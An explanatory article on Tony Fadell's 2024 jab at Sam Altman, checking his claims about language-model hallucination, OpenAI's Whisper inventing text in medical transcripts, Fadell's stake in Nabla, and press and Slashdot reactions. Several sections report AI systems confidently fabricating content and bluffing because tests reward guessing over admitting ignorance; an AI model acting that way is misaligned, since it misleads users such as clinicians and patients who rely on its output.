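# Tony Fadell's "I'm not Sam Altman" remark at TechCrunch Disrupt 2024

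## What did Tony Fadell say about Sam Altman, and in what setting?

On 29 October 2024 the engineer and investor Tony Fadell, who led the creation of the iPod at Apple, gave an interview on stage at TechCrunch Disrupt, a yearly conference for technology start-ups in San Francisco. Late in the interview he warned that people were adopting artificial intelligence without knowing what problems it causes, and he cited his own experience with it. "I've been doing AI for 15 years, people," he told the audience, "I'm not just spouting shit. I'm not Sam Altman, okay?" Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Slashdot's *'I'm Not Just Spouting Shit'* (2024), a short summary on a technology news discussion site, is the source of the quotation and reports that the line drew gasps.

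Fadell made the remark during a talk advertised as being about "deep tech" startups, young companies whose products depend on new science or difficult engineering. The official recording is TechCrunch's *Nest founder Tony Fadell on next generation of promising deep tech startups* (2024). Benzinga's *iPod Co-Creator Tony Fadell Dismisses ChatGPT Type LLMs* (2024) places the talk on a Tuesday, which makes it the 29th, although one index of TechCrunch's videos lists the recording under the 28th.

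### Fadell, Altman and OpenAI in October 2024

Fadell studied computer engineering at the University of Michigan, then joined General Magic, an Apple spin-off that worked on handheld communicators in the early 1990s, long before there was a market for them. Apple hired him in 2001. He ran the development of the iPod, then oversaw the iPhone's hardware until 2008, and in 2010 he founded Nest Labs with Matt Rogers, a former Apple colleague. Nest's first product was a learning thermostat, announced in 2011. Google bought the company in 2014 for $3.2 billion, as VentureBeat reported, and Fadell left two years later. He now invests through Build Collective, a fund with about 150 companies in its portfolio, according to *From software to hardware* (2026), a write-up of a later talk by the investment firm Insight Partners. The press still introduces him by his work at Apple. *Sam Altman needs Jony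 Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026) calls him the "father of the iPod" and a co-creator of the iPhone.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its board fired Altman in late 2023 and then reinstated him, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*).

Shortly before Fadell's interview, OpenAI had raised a large sum and lost several senior staff. On 2 October it announced $6.6 billion in new funding at a valuation of $157 billion (OpenAI, *New funding to scale the benefits of AI*, 2024). *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* (O'Brien, 2024) linked the round to a plan to move the company away from nonprofit control. The week before that announcement, chief technology officer Mira Murati and two research leaders had said they were leaving.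 Fortune (2024) then reported that only two of the eleven founders, Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, still worked there full-time. Six days before Fadell went on stage, Miles Brundage, a safety researcher who led a policy team, also announced his departure (Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024).

### The interview up to the jab

Most of the half-hour had nothing to do with Altman. Recall's *Nest founder Tony Fadell on next generation of promising deep tech startups* (2024), a machine-made summary with timings, lists the topics in order: Fadell started with the iPod and General Magic, moved on to management and the sale of Nest, and reached language models only after about 22 minutes. The timings are a rough guide because video-summarising software makes mistakes, but the order agrees with Benzinga's article, which was itself partly produced with AI tools and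 reviewed by editors.

While discussing management, Fadell distinguished bosses who fuss over details out of ego from those who do it for the sake of the mission. He praised the second kind, whom he called "mission-driven a**holes" (as censored by Benzinga), because he thought they criticise the work and not the people.

He then turned to what he called entitlement. In the 1990s, he said, General Magic refused to hire from the East Coast because people there expected drivers, company cars and a special executive toilet. He said Silicon Valley had now gone the same way, and he wanted to leave. In another article on the interview, from Benzinga, he compares his two big employers. At Apple "you couldn't hide", while at Google some staff took the bus in for lunch, had a massage and went home. He advised start-ups against hiring people who had spent 15 years there. *TechCrunch Disrupt 2024 highlights*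 (2024), by the company Yatta, gives Fadell two paragraphs, on hard work and complacency, and doesn't mention language models or Altman.

Fadell had been swearing cheerfully at large parts of the industry for some time before he turned to AI, so the jab's coarse language was not new to the audience. People probably gasped because he named one of the best-known executives in the business.

A few terms help explain his argument about AI. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. It is a generative model, which means that it composes new output instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers. It writes piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from the text so far, and a likely continuation can still be false. A hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or has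 no basis in the system's input. The models behind ChatGPT are also general-purpose models, which their developers want to handle almost any request. A task-specific model does one job, such as recognising speech or running a thermostat.

Fadell complained that LLMs are "know-it-alls". He said they were useful for some things, such as entertainment, but thought they made too many errors for people to adopt them everywhere. A year later, at the event that Insight Partners wrote up, he compared the know-it-all to a job candidate he would never hire, someone who says all the right things until you look behind the scenes and something doesn't add up. The comparison suggests that the problem is less the errors themselves than that they sound just like correct answers.

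He also explained why he thinks the industry builds such systems. LLMs are "trying to be this general thing", he said, according to Benzinga, "because we're trying to make science fiction happen." He named no company in that sentence, and his "we" covers the whole industry, including himself. But the description fits OpenAI, whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI opened its funding announcement that month with that mission.

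Fadell contrasted all this with what he called "artificial-specific models", which he said "work really well" and "don't hallucinate". He gave an example from his own work, the Nest thermostat, which used AI in 2011. Nest did not call it AI at the time. Fadell told the 2025 audience that people would have been scared by the idea of artificial intelligence changing their temperature.

The contrast holds for a thermostat, which can pick the wrong temperature but can't make up a fact, because it can only choose from a short list of settings. It is too simple as a general rule, because a model can be both task-specific and generative, and a narrow job doesn't guarantee a short list of outputs. A speech recogniser that composes its transcript word by word has a single job but can still write down something nobody said. Fadell also has a financial interest in the distinction. Insight Partners describes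 the companies he backs as built on narrow, well-understood training data, with no off-the-shelf LLMs.

According to Slashdot, he then cited a University of Michigan study as finding hallucinations in 90% of the patient reports ChatGPT had generated, and said that such errors could kill people. He seems to have garbled the finding, which concerned a transcription tool. It is also unclear what the 90% referred to, since Slashdot's summary says reports and Recall's says doctors. In either version, his point was that "we're all adopting this thing" and "we don't know what problems it causes."

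### The wording of the jab and its place in the argument

Two outlets printed the remark in slightly different words. Slashdot's version is quoted at the top of this section. Sherwood News' *iPod creator Tony Fadell* has the same claim of fifteen years, followed by "so I'm not just spouting shit ... I'm not Sam Altman" and, after another ellipsis, "You've got to know what you're using." The ellipses are Sherwood's. Its version also has an extra "so" near the start and no "okay?". Slashdot shows no omission at the first ellipsis, so either Sherwood was marking a pause or Slashdot left out words without marking the omission. Only the recording can settle the exact wording, but both outlets agree on the two phrases that made the news, and the differences don't change what he meant.

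It is harder to tell when Fadell made the jab. Recall's summary omits it, and Slashdot opens with it because it was the news, so its position there is little help with the timing. The best clue is the extra sentence in Sherwood's account, "You've got to know what you're using." That sentence belongs with the warning about errors that nobody tracks, so the jab most likely came during the medical example or very close to it.

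The remark's placement fits its purpose. Fadell argued roughly that LLMs make things up, that people now use them where a made-up detail can hurt someone, and that users can't see how often this happens. A listener could check each of those claims without knowing anything about him. But he was a hardware man criticizing the most popular technology at a start-up conference, and he had reason to expect people to dismiss him as just another celebrity with opinions about AI. He answered that objection by citing his fifteen years in AI (a figure that depends on how one counts). Sherwood's "so" makes explicit the inference that Fadell isn't making it up because he has done this for a long time.

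Fadell said "I'm not Sam Altman" straight after "I'm not just spouting shit", so he almost certainly meant that Altman does, though the remark doesn't literally accuse him of it. In the words that Slashdot and Sherwood quote, Fadell did not point to anything Altman had said or got wrong. Only minutes earlier, he had praised bosses who criticise the work and not the person, but here he criticised Altman personally without criticising his work.

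### What Fadell asked for

Fadell made a fairly practical request, in two parts, alongside the insult. According to Recall, he made the request just before the medical example, so the example showed why it was needed.

The first part was something like a LinkedIn profile for every AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for its user). As Recall summarises Fadell's idea, a business about to "hire" an agent should be able to look up what its developers trained it on, what its limits are and what biases it may have, much as it would read a candidate's CV. The comparison follows from the know-it-all complaint, since a business worried that an agent merely sounds right would want to check its background.

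The second part was regulation requiring disclosure of training data and of errors, including hallucinations. Slashdot and Sherwood both report Fadell's call for transparency, and Slashdot also reports his call for government rules, so this part is better supported than the LinkedIn comparison. The two parts also depend on each other, because an AI company free to write its own profile could leave out its error rate, much as people tend to leave jobs that went badly off their LinkedIn profiles.

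Fadell treated a lack of disclosure and what engineers call the black-box problem as the same thing. His complaint that "we don't even know how it works" describes the black-box problem, which is that even the developers of a large model cannot fully trace why it gave a particular answer. Disclosure would not fix that. A hospital with a complete list of training data and an accurate error rate would still not know why the software invented a symptom, but it would know how often to expect this, which is most of what it needs to decide whether to buy.

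The law has since addressed the part of his request about data. In the European Union, any general-purpose model that reaches the market after 2 August 2025 must come with a public summary of its training content, and older models have until August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site. California's AB 2013 requires developers of public generative AI systems to publish similar documentation. It remains in force while a federal appeals court considers a challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the court had not ruled by 28 November 2026, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) lists the items that the California law requires, which include the sources of the data, its copyright status and the use of synthetic data, but not error rates.

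## Did the evidence Fadell gave hold up?

The 90% figure that Slashdot reported was the weakest part of Fadell's case. His likely source is an Associated Press (AP) investigation published three days before the interview, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). It describes the failings of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. The article mentions a University of Michigan researcher who kept finding hallucinations, and much of it is about hospitals, so the overlap with Fadell's version is probably not a coincidence, although the details differ.

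| | Fadell's version | What the Michigan researcher found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | ChatGPT | Whisper |
| Material | Patient reports | Recordings of public meetings |
| Share with hallucinations | 90% | 8 in 10 |
| Basis | A university study | One researcher's count of the transcripts he had inspected |

The two tools are easy to confuse because OpenAI makes both and has built Whisper into some versions of ChatGPT. The change from public meetings to medical notes matters more, because a count from the meetings is not evidence about the notes. The researcher also made his count before he started trying to improve the model. Two other developers gave Burke and Schellmann similarly alarming figures. One found hallucinations in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and the other found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. These are informal counts by people who had already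 run into the problem, so they are a poor guide to how common it is.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the rate more carefully. They used nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings of people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it. They cut the interviews into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. The text Whisper invented tended to change between runs while the accurate text stayed the same, so a program could flag clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than what the speaker had said. The researchers checked those by hand and found that 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total, had produced hallucinations. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a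 recipe involving softened butter and a large mixing bowl.

The two runs of those clips produced 312 transcripts with hallucinations. The researchers classed 38% of these as harmful, which the AP article rounds to nearly 40%. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained invented names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained false signs of authority, such as made-up web links. The total is probably an undercount, because the method misses any hallucination that came out the same both times. Schellmann co-wrote both the study and the AP article, so the article doesn't independently confirm the study, though the article's other interviews are separate evidence.

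A rate of 1.4% could be consistent with 8 in 10, because the clips averaged ten seconds and a public meeting can last for hours. If each ten-second stretch has an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, a 19-minute recording has about an 80% chance of containing at least one, and a 15-minute doctor's appointment about 72%. This is a rough estimate, because real errors cluster and Whisper handles long recordings differently from short clips. Still, Fadell's number was more plausible than his account of its source. At best, though, Fadell's figure describes an old version of Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced hallucinations.

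### Whisper in hospitals, and Fadell's stake in Nabla

The main point of the medical example still holds after these corrections. Hospitals were using software built on Whisper even though OpenAI had warned against using it in "high-risk domains". The main hospital example in Burke and Schellmann was Nabla, a company that makes an AI medical scribe, software that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the notes. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe, for an estimated 7 million visits.

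Whisper can invent medical details, and in one transcript it made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". But the article doesn't describe any patient harmed by such an error, and it notes that the effects are hard to know because appointments are confidential. Fadell's warning that these errors could kill people was reasonable, but no known case supported it.

Fadell was an investor in Nabla. Cathay Innovation (2024), the venture capital firm that led Nabla's second large funding round, listed him among the company's investors on 8 January 2024, more than nine months before the TechCrunch interview. He also said he was an investor in January 2026, on the Newcomer Podcast's *Tony Fadell Unfiltered on Apple, OpenAI & the Next Big Device* (2026). Femtech Insider's list of investors in a 2021 round doesn't include him. That list may be incomplete, but he most likely first invested between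 that round and January 2024. His fund, Build Collective, also took part in Nabla's $70 million round in June 2025 (Nabla, 2025).

If the AP article was his source, Fadell took a story whose main hospital example was a company he had invested in and retold it as a story about ChatGPT. There is no sign he did this on purpose. He may have heard about the article second-hand, which would also explain the wrong details. But his stake in the company was relevant to his remarks, and Slashdot's summary of them doesn't mention it.

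Nabla (2024) answered the AP article the day before Fadell spoke. The company said it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, which it based on Whisper and trained on 7,000 hours of recorded medical appointments. A second system drafts a note from the transcript, splits the note into individual facts and uses an LLM to check each one against the transcript and the patient's context. The doctor then reviews the result, so the transcript doesn't go straight into the patient's record.

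Nabla also defended its practice of erasing the audio. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, had told the AP that nobody can catch errors without the original recording. Nabla replied that keeping every recording by default would cause more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Doctors could store a recording, it said, if their employer's rules allowed it and the patient agreed.

The fact check should catch false details that the note-writing system adds, because the transcript won't support them. But if the speech recogniser inserts a drug that nobody mentioned, the drug will already be in the transcript and will pass the check unless it conflicts with the system's information about the patient. The only safeguard then is a doctor who remembers the conversation and reads the note properly.

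Two days after its first reply, Nabla (2024) published a test in which its model produced no hallucinations on the 187 clips. The result is less impressive because researchers had picked those clips for Whisper's hallucinations in spring 2023, and by that December Whisper hallucinated on only 12 of them. The clips also weren't recorded at medical appointments. Nabla's other statistic, that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million appointments, covers only the errors that doctors noticed.

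### Do task-specific models hallucinate?

Fadell's claim that task-specific models "don't hallucinate" is false for Whisper, the tool his medical example seems to have come from. Whisper only transcribes and translates speech, but it is also a generative model.

An encoder first converts the sound into numbers. A decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the text so far. Clear speech narrows the options, but during a pause or over background noise, the decoder relies more on what usually comes next in the text it was trained on. Any phrase it invents also influences the next one, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) identifies this feedback as something that makes the hallucinations worse.

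The data from Koenecke and colleagues fit this explanation. Clips in which Whisper hallucinated had a larger share of silence or noise. Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, who pause more, compared with 1.2% of clips from the control group. Sometimes it added stock phrases from online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!" after one speaker trailed off while telling the story of Cinderella.

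Researchers have since tested Whisper on audio with no speech. Any text it produces from such audio is a hallucination, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that one large version of Whisper hallucinated on 87% of these recordings. They cut this to 27% by adjusting signals inside the encoder, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. An earlier test by Barański and colleagues put the same version at 40%, so the result seems to depend heavily on which sounds researchers choose. These stress tests don't measure error rates on ordinary recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which uses 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds, says Whisper still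 writes sentences over audio without speech.

Newer speech recognisers from developers other than OpenAI also hallucinate. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of people speaking in whispers, three of them wrote text for 25% to 29% of files where they should have written nothing. A model the researchers had trained to account for uncertain audio did so for 4.5%. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI, because recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 clips. That comparison favoured Whisper's rivals, since it used clips on which Whisper had already failed.

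A system can avoid hallucinating if it can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than ChatGPT. The paper, three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, attributes hallucination in LLMs to two stages of training.

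In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training leads to errors even when the text contains none. For patternless facts, the error rate should be at least about as high as the share that appears only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

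Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that tests subtract points for mistakes and state the penalty in the question. With a nine-point penalty, the same guess would lose six points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only if the model was more than 90% sure.

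This supports part of what Fadell said. "Know-it-all" is a fair name for a system trained for exams where a blank answer scores zero. A narrow model may also face fewer questions about obscure facts. But developers could penalise confident guessing in a general-purpose model too, and narrow models can also be rewarded for the wrong behaviour. For example, the standard accuracy measure for speech recognition compares a transcript with the words somebody spoke, so it gives a model no credit for staying silent when nobody is speaking.

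Fadell gave a better version of his argument on the Newcomer Podcast, where he said that Nabla and similar companies work in a very specific context and put guard rails on what their systems will and won't answer. Saying that these systems are designed to refuse some questions is easier to defend than claiming that narrow models don't hallucinate. The distinction between narrow and general-purpose models is also less clear than he made it sound. Nabla first built its product on OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4, and in 2024 planned to adapt open-source models instead, according to Cathay Innovation.

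General-purpose models also vary enormously in how often they bluff. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test from the firm Artificial Analysis that has 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions that a model failed to get right:

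hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave false answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, although that is only a fifth of all the questions. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give a correct one, so users can't tell from it how many errors to expect in everyday use.

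In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported bluffing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All four are general-purpose models, so breadth alone can't explain the bluffing. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But on these figures, Fadell's complaint still fits OpenAI better than Google.

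A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate (1%) on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, presumably because it declines almost every question it can't answer.

### Fifteen years of AI

Nest was founded in 2010, about 14 years before the interview, and its thermostat came out in 2011, 13 years before. Fadell's figure of 15 years requires rounding up or including work he did before the company existed. He had also left Nest eight years before the interview. Such rounding is ordinary on a conference stage, and his claim depends more on whether the thermostat was AI at all.

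Owners of ordinary programmable thermostats have to enter a schedule, and many never bother. The Nest thermostat created one from the owner's manual adjustments. Each time someone turned the dial, it stored the change with the time and day, and after about a week it had enough of these to create a schedule. If someone had turned the heating down at around 11 on several nights, the thermostat started doing so automatically. It kept updating the schedule after that, giving more weight to repeated changes than to single ones, so one cold evening didn't rewrite it. A motion sensor also helped it estimate when everyone was out, and it then switched to an energy-saving temperature.

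The Nest thermostat is AI by a broad definition. Nobody at Nest wrote a rule about 11 o'clock for that household. The thermostat inferred it from examples, which is roughly what machine learning means. But it was learning a few habits from a few dozen turns of a dial, and its mistakes were much easier to notice than an LLM's. When it got something wrong, the owner felt cold and corrected it, whereas a doctor may not notice an invented symptom in a fluent note. Fadell's work on the thermostat is a good reason to listen to him about how to put AI into a product, but it gave him no special knowledge of how often LLMs make things up. For that he had to rely on other people's numbers.

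## How did the press and online readers react?

The remark got little coverage, and the outlets that reported on the interview disagreed about what the news was. Three of them focused on Altman. Slashdot wrote in its headline that Fadell "Slams Sam Altman". Sherwood News went further, writing in its headline that Fadell had said Altman "is just 'spouting shit'", which Fadell had only implied. Sharma, in *Apple iPod creator Tony Fadell on ChatGPT creator OpenAI CEO*, a short item on an Indian telecoms site, kept the remark in the first person in the headline and wrote that Fadell "took aim at" Altman.

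Business Insider, the best-known outlet to cover the interview, left Altman out. Its article *'Father of the iPod' says Apple's staggered AI rollout is smart* (2024) led with Fadell's defence of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features Apple had released for iPhones the day before he spoke. Fadell said that people had called the features "meh", but that they worked and Apple could build on them. He preferred that to a larger model that "does everything but does nothing well". By Recall's rough timings, he turned to Apple only about two minutes after the medical example, so Business Insider probably left Altman out based on what it thought its readers would care about.

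Business Insider also quoted Fadell as saying "I know how these models are built" and "I know the algorithms behind them", which seems to conflict with his complaint, in Slashdot's account, that "we don't even know how it works". Both can be true, since knowing the algorithms doesn't solve the black-box problem. But he made the first claim to show his expertise and the second to warn that nobody has enough of it. None of these outlets printed both, so their readers couldn't compare them.

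Benzinga led with the "science fiction" line and Silicon Valley's entitlement, and it didn't mention Altman either. It left out Fadell's own medical example, though its background section covered Google's tests of a medical chatbot at the Mayo Clinic and a 2023 study suggesting that chatbots such as ChatGPT could be more empathetic than doctors. Benzinga returned to the interview in May 2025 to cover his complaints about Google's staff, in *iPod Creator Says Apple's Hard-Edged Work Culture Beats Google's*.

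None of these outlets appears to have checked the medical figure, although its probable source, an AP article, had been published three days before Fadell spoke. Slashdot repeated the 90% figure second-hand, linking to TechCrunch's own report. Sherwood News wrote that Fadell "may very well be correct" about the dangers of secrecy, and cited a "recent study" of medical use without naming it. If this was the study Fadell had mentioned on stage, Sherwood's citation added no independent support for his claim.

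Fadell praised Apple's smaller model because it runs on the phone and, he joked, "doesn't require nuclear power". Business Insider explained the joke by noting that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all recently announced nuclear energy deals, including one to reopen a plant at Three Mile Island.

### Reach, and the lack of a reply

No major newspaper or news agency seems to have reported the remark. An index of TechCrunch's videos lists 2,221 views for the recording, on a channel with 646,000 subscribers, but the count is undated and may have grown since. Still, most people who came across the remark probably read it in a headline or short summary, without the argument around it.

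Searches found no public reply from Altman or OpenAI, and none of the reports quotes a response or mentions asking for one. When Edwards interviewed Fadell in November 2026, Fortune asked OpenAI for comment on its plans for a physical device, but the article doesn't mention the 2024 remark. Altman may never have heard the insult, so the lack of a reply doesn't show what he thought of it.

### The Slashdot discussion

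Slashdot readers left 86 comments under the site's two-paragraph summary, and the dated ones are from 31 October, two days after the interview. These comments are the best-preserved public reaction, since searches turned up no readable thread on Hacker News, Reddit or X. They can't measure public opinion, because they come from self-selected readers of one technical site, and a few people wrote a large share of them. Many commenters were also reacting to the summary rather than the interview. Still, several of their arguments are better than any in the press coverage.

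Few of those who reacted said much about Altman. One joked that Fadell could at least be trusted to spout "slightly different shit". Most of the discussion was about whether Fadell was right about AI.

Early in the discussion, a reader suggested that Fadell's medical figure must have come from the Michigan researcher's finding about Whisper. The reader credited the story to Reuters instead of the AP but identified the likely source, which none of the press reports had done.

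Even after the correction, someone else in the thread objected that ChatGPT had never shown them anything near a 90% error rate. Another person replied that the figure was for transcribing medical recordings, where specialist vocabulary makes mistakes more likely. They didn't vouch for the number, but thought it more plausible for that task than for ChatGPT in general.

Another commenter rejected the word "hallucination", arguing that an LLM makes up everything it writes and that people only use the word when the result is bad. The reader who had traced the Whisper story replied that even a fairly small LLM contains far more facts than the average person knows. Both points have some merit, but a hospital choosing software would still need to know its error rate.

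One reader argued that there was nothing to worry about because "no one is using AI in safety or other critical contexts". The reader cited the limited use of self-driving cars and Apple's decision to abandon its car project after spending billions. Those are fair examples of caution, but hospitals were already using Whisper-based software to draft patient notes, so Fadell was right on this point.

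Two readers disputed Fadell's claim of 15 years in AI. The first listed what people have meant by "AI" over the decades, from computer opponents in video games to today's large models. This reader argued that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, only took off in 2012, and that the kind of model behind ChatGPT came several years later. The reader concluded that Fadell must have been talking about older machine-learning methods. The second reader had owned Nest thermostats for more than a decade and considered them no more AI than "a well-designed spreadsheet".

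The thermostat counts as AI on a broad definition, and the first reader's own list dates machine learning to the 1980s, so neither objection shows that Fadell was lying. Someone replied, "If everything is AI, then nothing is AI." The objections are stronger together, because a definition broad enough to include the thermostat doesn't make its designer an authority on ChatGPT.

The liveliest argument began when a reader responded to Fadell's complaint about not knowing how AI works. The reader wrote that nobody knows how Fadell's brain works either, so if people had to understand something completely before trusting it, they couldn't trust him or anybody else.

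The first answer was that people have overwhelming experience of human brains, even without a full explanation of them. Others gave examples of that experience. Parents leave their children with the grandparents for a weekend because they have known them long enough to predict that nothing terrible will happen. Doctors go through years of teachers, examiners and supervised hospital work before anyone lets them make decisions that could kill a patient. The commenter who made this point asked what AI has that is comparable. The original reader still disagreed, and replied that every day people trust things they don't understand.

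That is a good objection to Fadell's sentence as he said it, but his argument holds up better if AI needs a track record instead of an explanation, as commenters suggested in reply. In a side dispute over whether anyone really knows how gravity works, one participant said it was enough, for practical purposes, that gravity works consistently, and that generative AI does not. Fadell was asking for this kind of record when he demanded disclosure of errors. His idea of a LinkedIn-style profile for AI agents, which Slashdot's summary left out, would have suited the commenter who brought up doctors' training even better. But AI systems can also acquire a track record, so this reason for distrust weakens if developers test their systems thoroughly and publish the results.

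Other readers denied that LLMs are a mystery but disagreed about how they work. The first comment in the thread described them as "lossy most-common-path word generation". Several people objected that this describes a Markov chain, a much simpler system that chooses each step from its current state alone, for example the next word from the last one or two. An LLM uses all the text it is given. One reader imagined an input that opens with an instruction to write "banana" and ignore everything else, followed by a long passage of Dickens. A chain that uses only the last few words would continue the Dickens, while an LLM can follow the instruction.

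That quarrel was partly about definitions, since an LLM also fits the description if its "current state" includes the whole text so far. Neither side addressed the black-box problem Fadell had complained about.

**Lawsuits or regulation.** One reader thought the law already dealt with the problem because anyone harmed by AI, as with any other tool, can sue both the organisation that used it and the company that made it. Another replied, "Well I'll remember to file a civil suit against the hospital after I'm dead," which other readers voted up to a score of 5, the highest on the site. A third commenter partly defended the first position, arguing that the laws that let injured people sue are themselves a kind of regulation, but worried that companies could weaken those laws with agreements like the ones software users accept without reading.

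A dead patient's family can often sue, so the joke isn't quite an answer. The bigger difficulty is proof, because the family would first have to find out that the software had invented something. That is hard if the company has erased the recording, as Nabla does by default. Requiring companies to publish their error rates would help before anyone was hurt, and might also give a court some evidence afterwards.

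**Narrow tools.** Fadell's preference for specialised systems drew the most support. One reader expected hallucination to remain part of how LLMs work, and thought that how impressive an AI product was depended mostly on how targeted it was. In this reader's view, an online shop could use a model that knows only about product listings to write its descriptions, but shouldn't add an all-purpose ChatGPT to its site. The reader also predicted that spending on all-purpose AI would prove to be another bubble and burst within a few years.

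Another commenter described a stricter design, in which the AI would choose from a set of approved options, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book, and log its reasons. Like the Nest thermostat, it could choose badly but couldn't make up a new option. If it thought it needed to depart from the normal procedure, it would have to pass the decision to a person, as an apprentice would.

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI in the thread came from a reader who thought the company was using the wrong kind of model for transcription. A generative model can produce different outputs from the same input, which is useful for a chatbot or a robot artist but not for a transcript. The reader wanted a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input, with good estimates of its confidence. The reader said OpenAI had spent a billion dollars on a "nice hammer" and was now using it on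 every problem. Another reader defended the technology, saying it had made it possible to create cover art for songs without learning professional graphics software. The critic replied that image generators aren't LLMs and that nobody wants creativity in a transcript.

The critic was right about creativity but overstated the importance of determinism. A deterministic model can insert the same imaginary drug every time it transcribes the same recording. The confidence estimates would be more useful, because a program could leave a gap where confidence was low for the doctor to fill in.

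One participant reckoned that AI does about 80% of a job, but checking the remaining 20% can take most of the time the whole job would have taken. Another replied that this depends on the task. LLMs are very good at tidying up text, they said, but if a person has to look up a fact to check the answer, they might as well have looked it up in the first place.

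## What did the remark show about Fadell's view of Altman and OpenAI, and was it fair?

The 2024 remark alone shows very little about Fadell's view of Altman, since Fadell implied that Altman talks without knowledge but gave no example. His later interviews are more informative, especially two long podcasts from 2026, but they are an imperfect guide to what he had in mind in 2024 because some of his complaints are about things OpenAI did only later.

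### What Fadell has said since

Fadell's complaint about overclaiming is the closest to his original jab. On the Newcomer Podcast in January 2026, he dismissed reaching AGI through LLMs as "all fucking bullshit", a blunter version of the complaint Benzinga reported in 2024, that the industry was "trying to make science fiction happen". He expects better results from combining LLMs with world models, which are systems that represent how the physical world behaves. The LLM would handle the language, and a question about chemistry would go to a model that contains the rules of chemistry.

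Fadell accuses Apple as well as OpenAI of overselling. He told the podcast that Apple's promotion of an "AI-first phone" was "complete bullshit", a quotation AppleInsider also printed, though he had defended Apple's AI features in 2024. He seems to object to hype in general, and Altman was probably the most recognisable example he could give a start-up audience.

Fadell also thinks OpenAI doesn't know what it is selling. In January he called its approach "spray and pray", citing its moves into health and advertising. In June he said in Lenny's Newsletter's *Father of the iPod and iPhone on building taste, judgment, and creativity* (2026) that ChatGPT was "just a technology demo that went viral" and that OpenAI had turned to proper products too late. He compared the company to Netscape, whose browser brought many people onto the web in the 1990s before they had much reason to use it every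 day.

Others had made this criticism before him. In July 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Simon Willison quoted on a blog, pointed out that OpenAI had taken six months to release a ChatGPT app for iPhones and eight months for Android. Narayanan thought Anthropic had also neglected products, but that both companies were starting to change.

Fadell now cites Anthropic as the company that got this right. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "doing a great job" of turning it into a real business, beginning with coding, which suits a technology built around language. Fadell had been trying its model, Claude, and found it confusing to install. But in June he said that leaked source code for Claude had disgusted experienced software engineers because it was so brittle and unreadable.

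His praise for Anthropic doesn't fit easily with what he said in 2024, because Claude is the kind of general-purpose model he was criticising then. By 2026 he accepted a large general model if a company had aimed it at a particular job and added guard rails. That makes his quarrel with OpenAI more about how Altman runs the business than about the technology.

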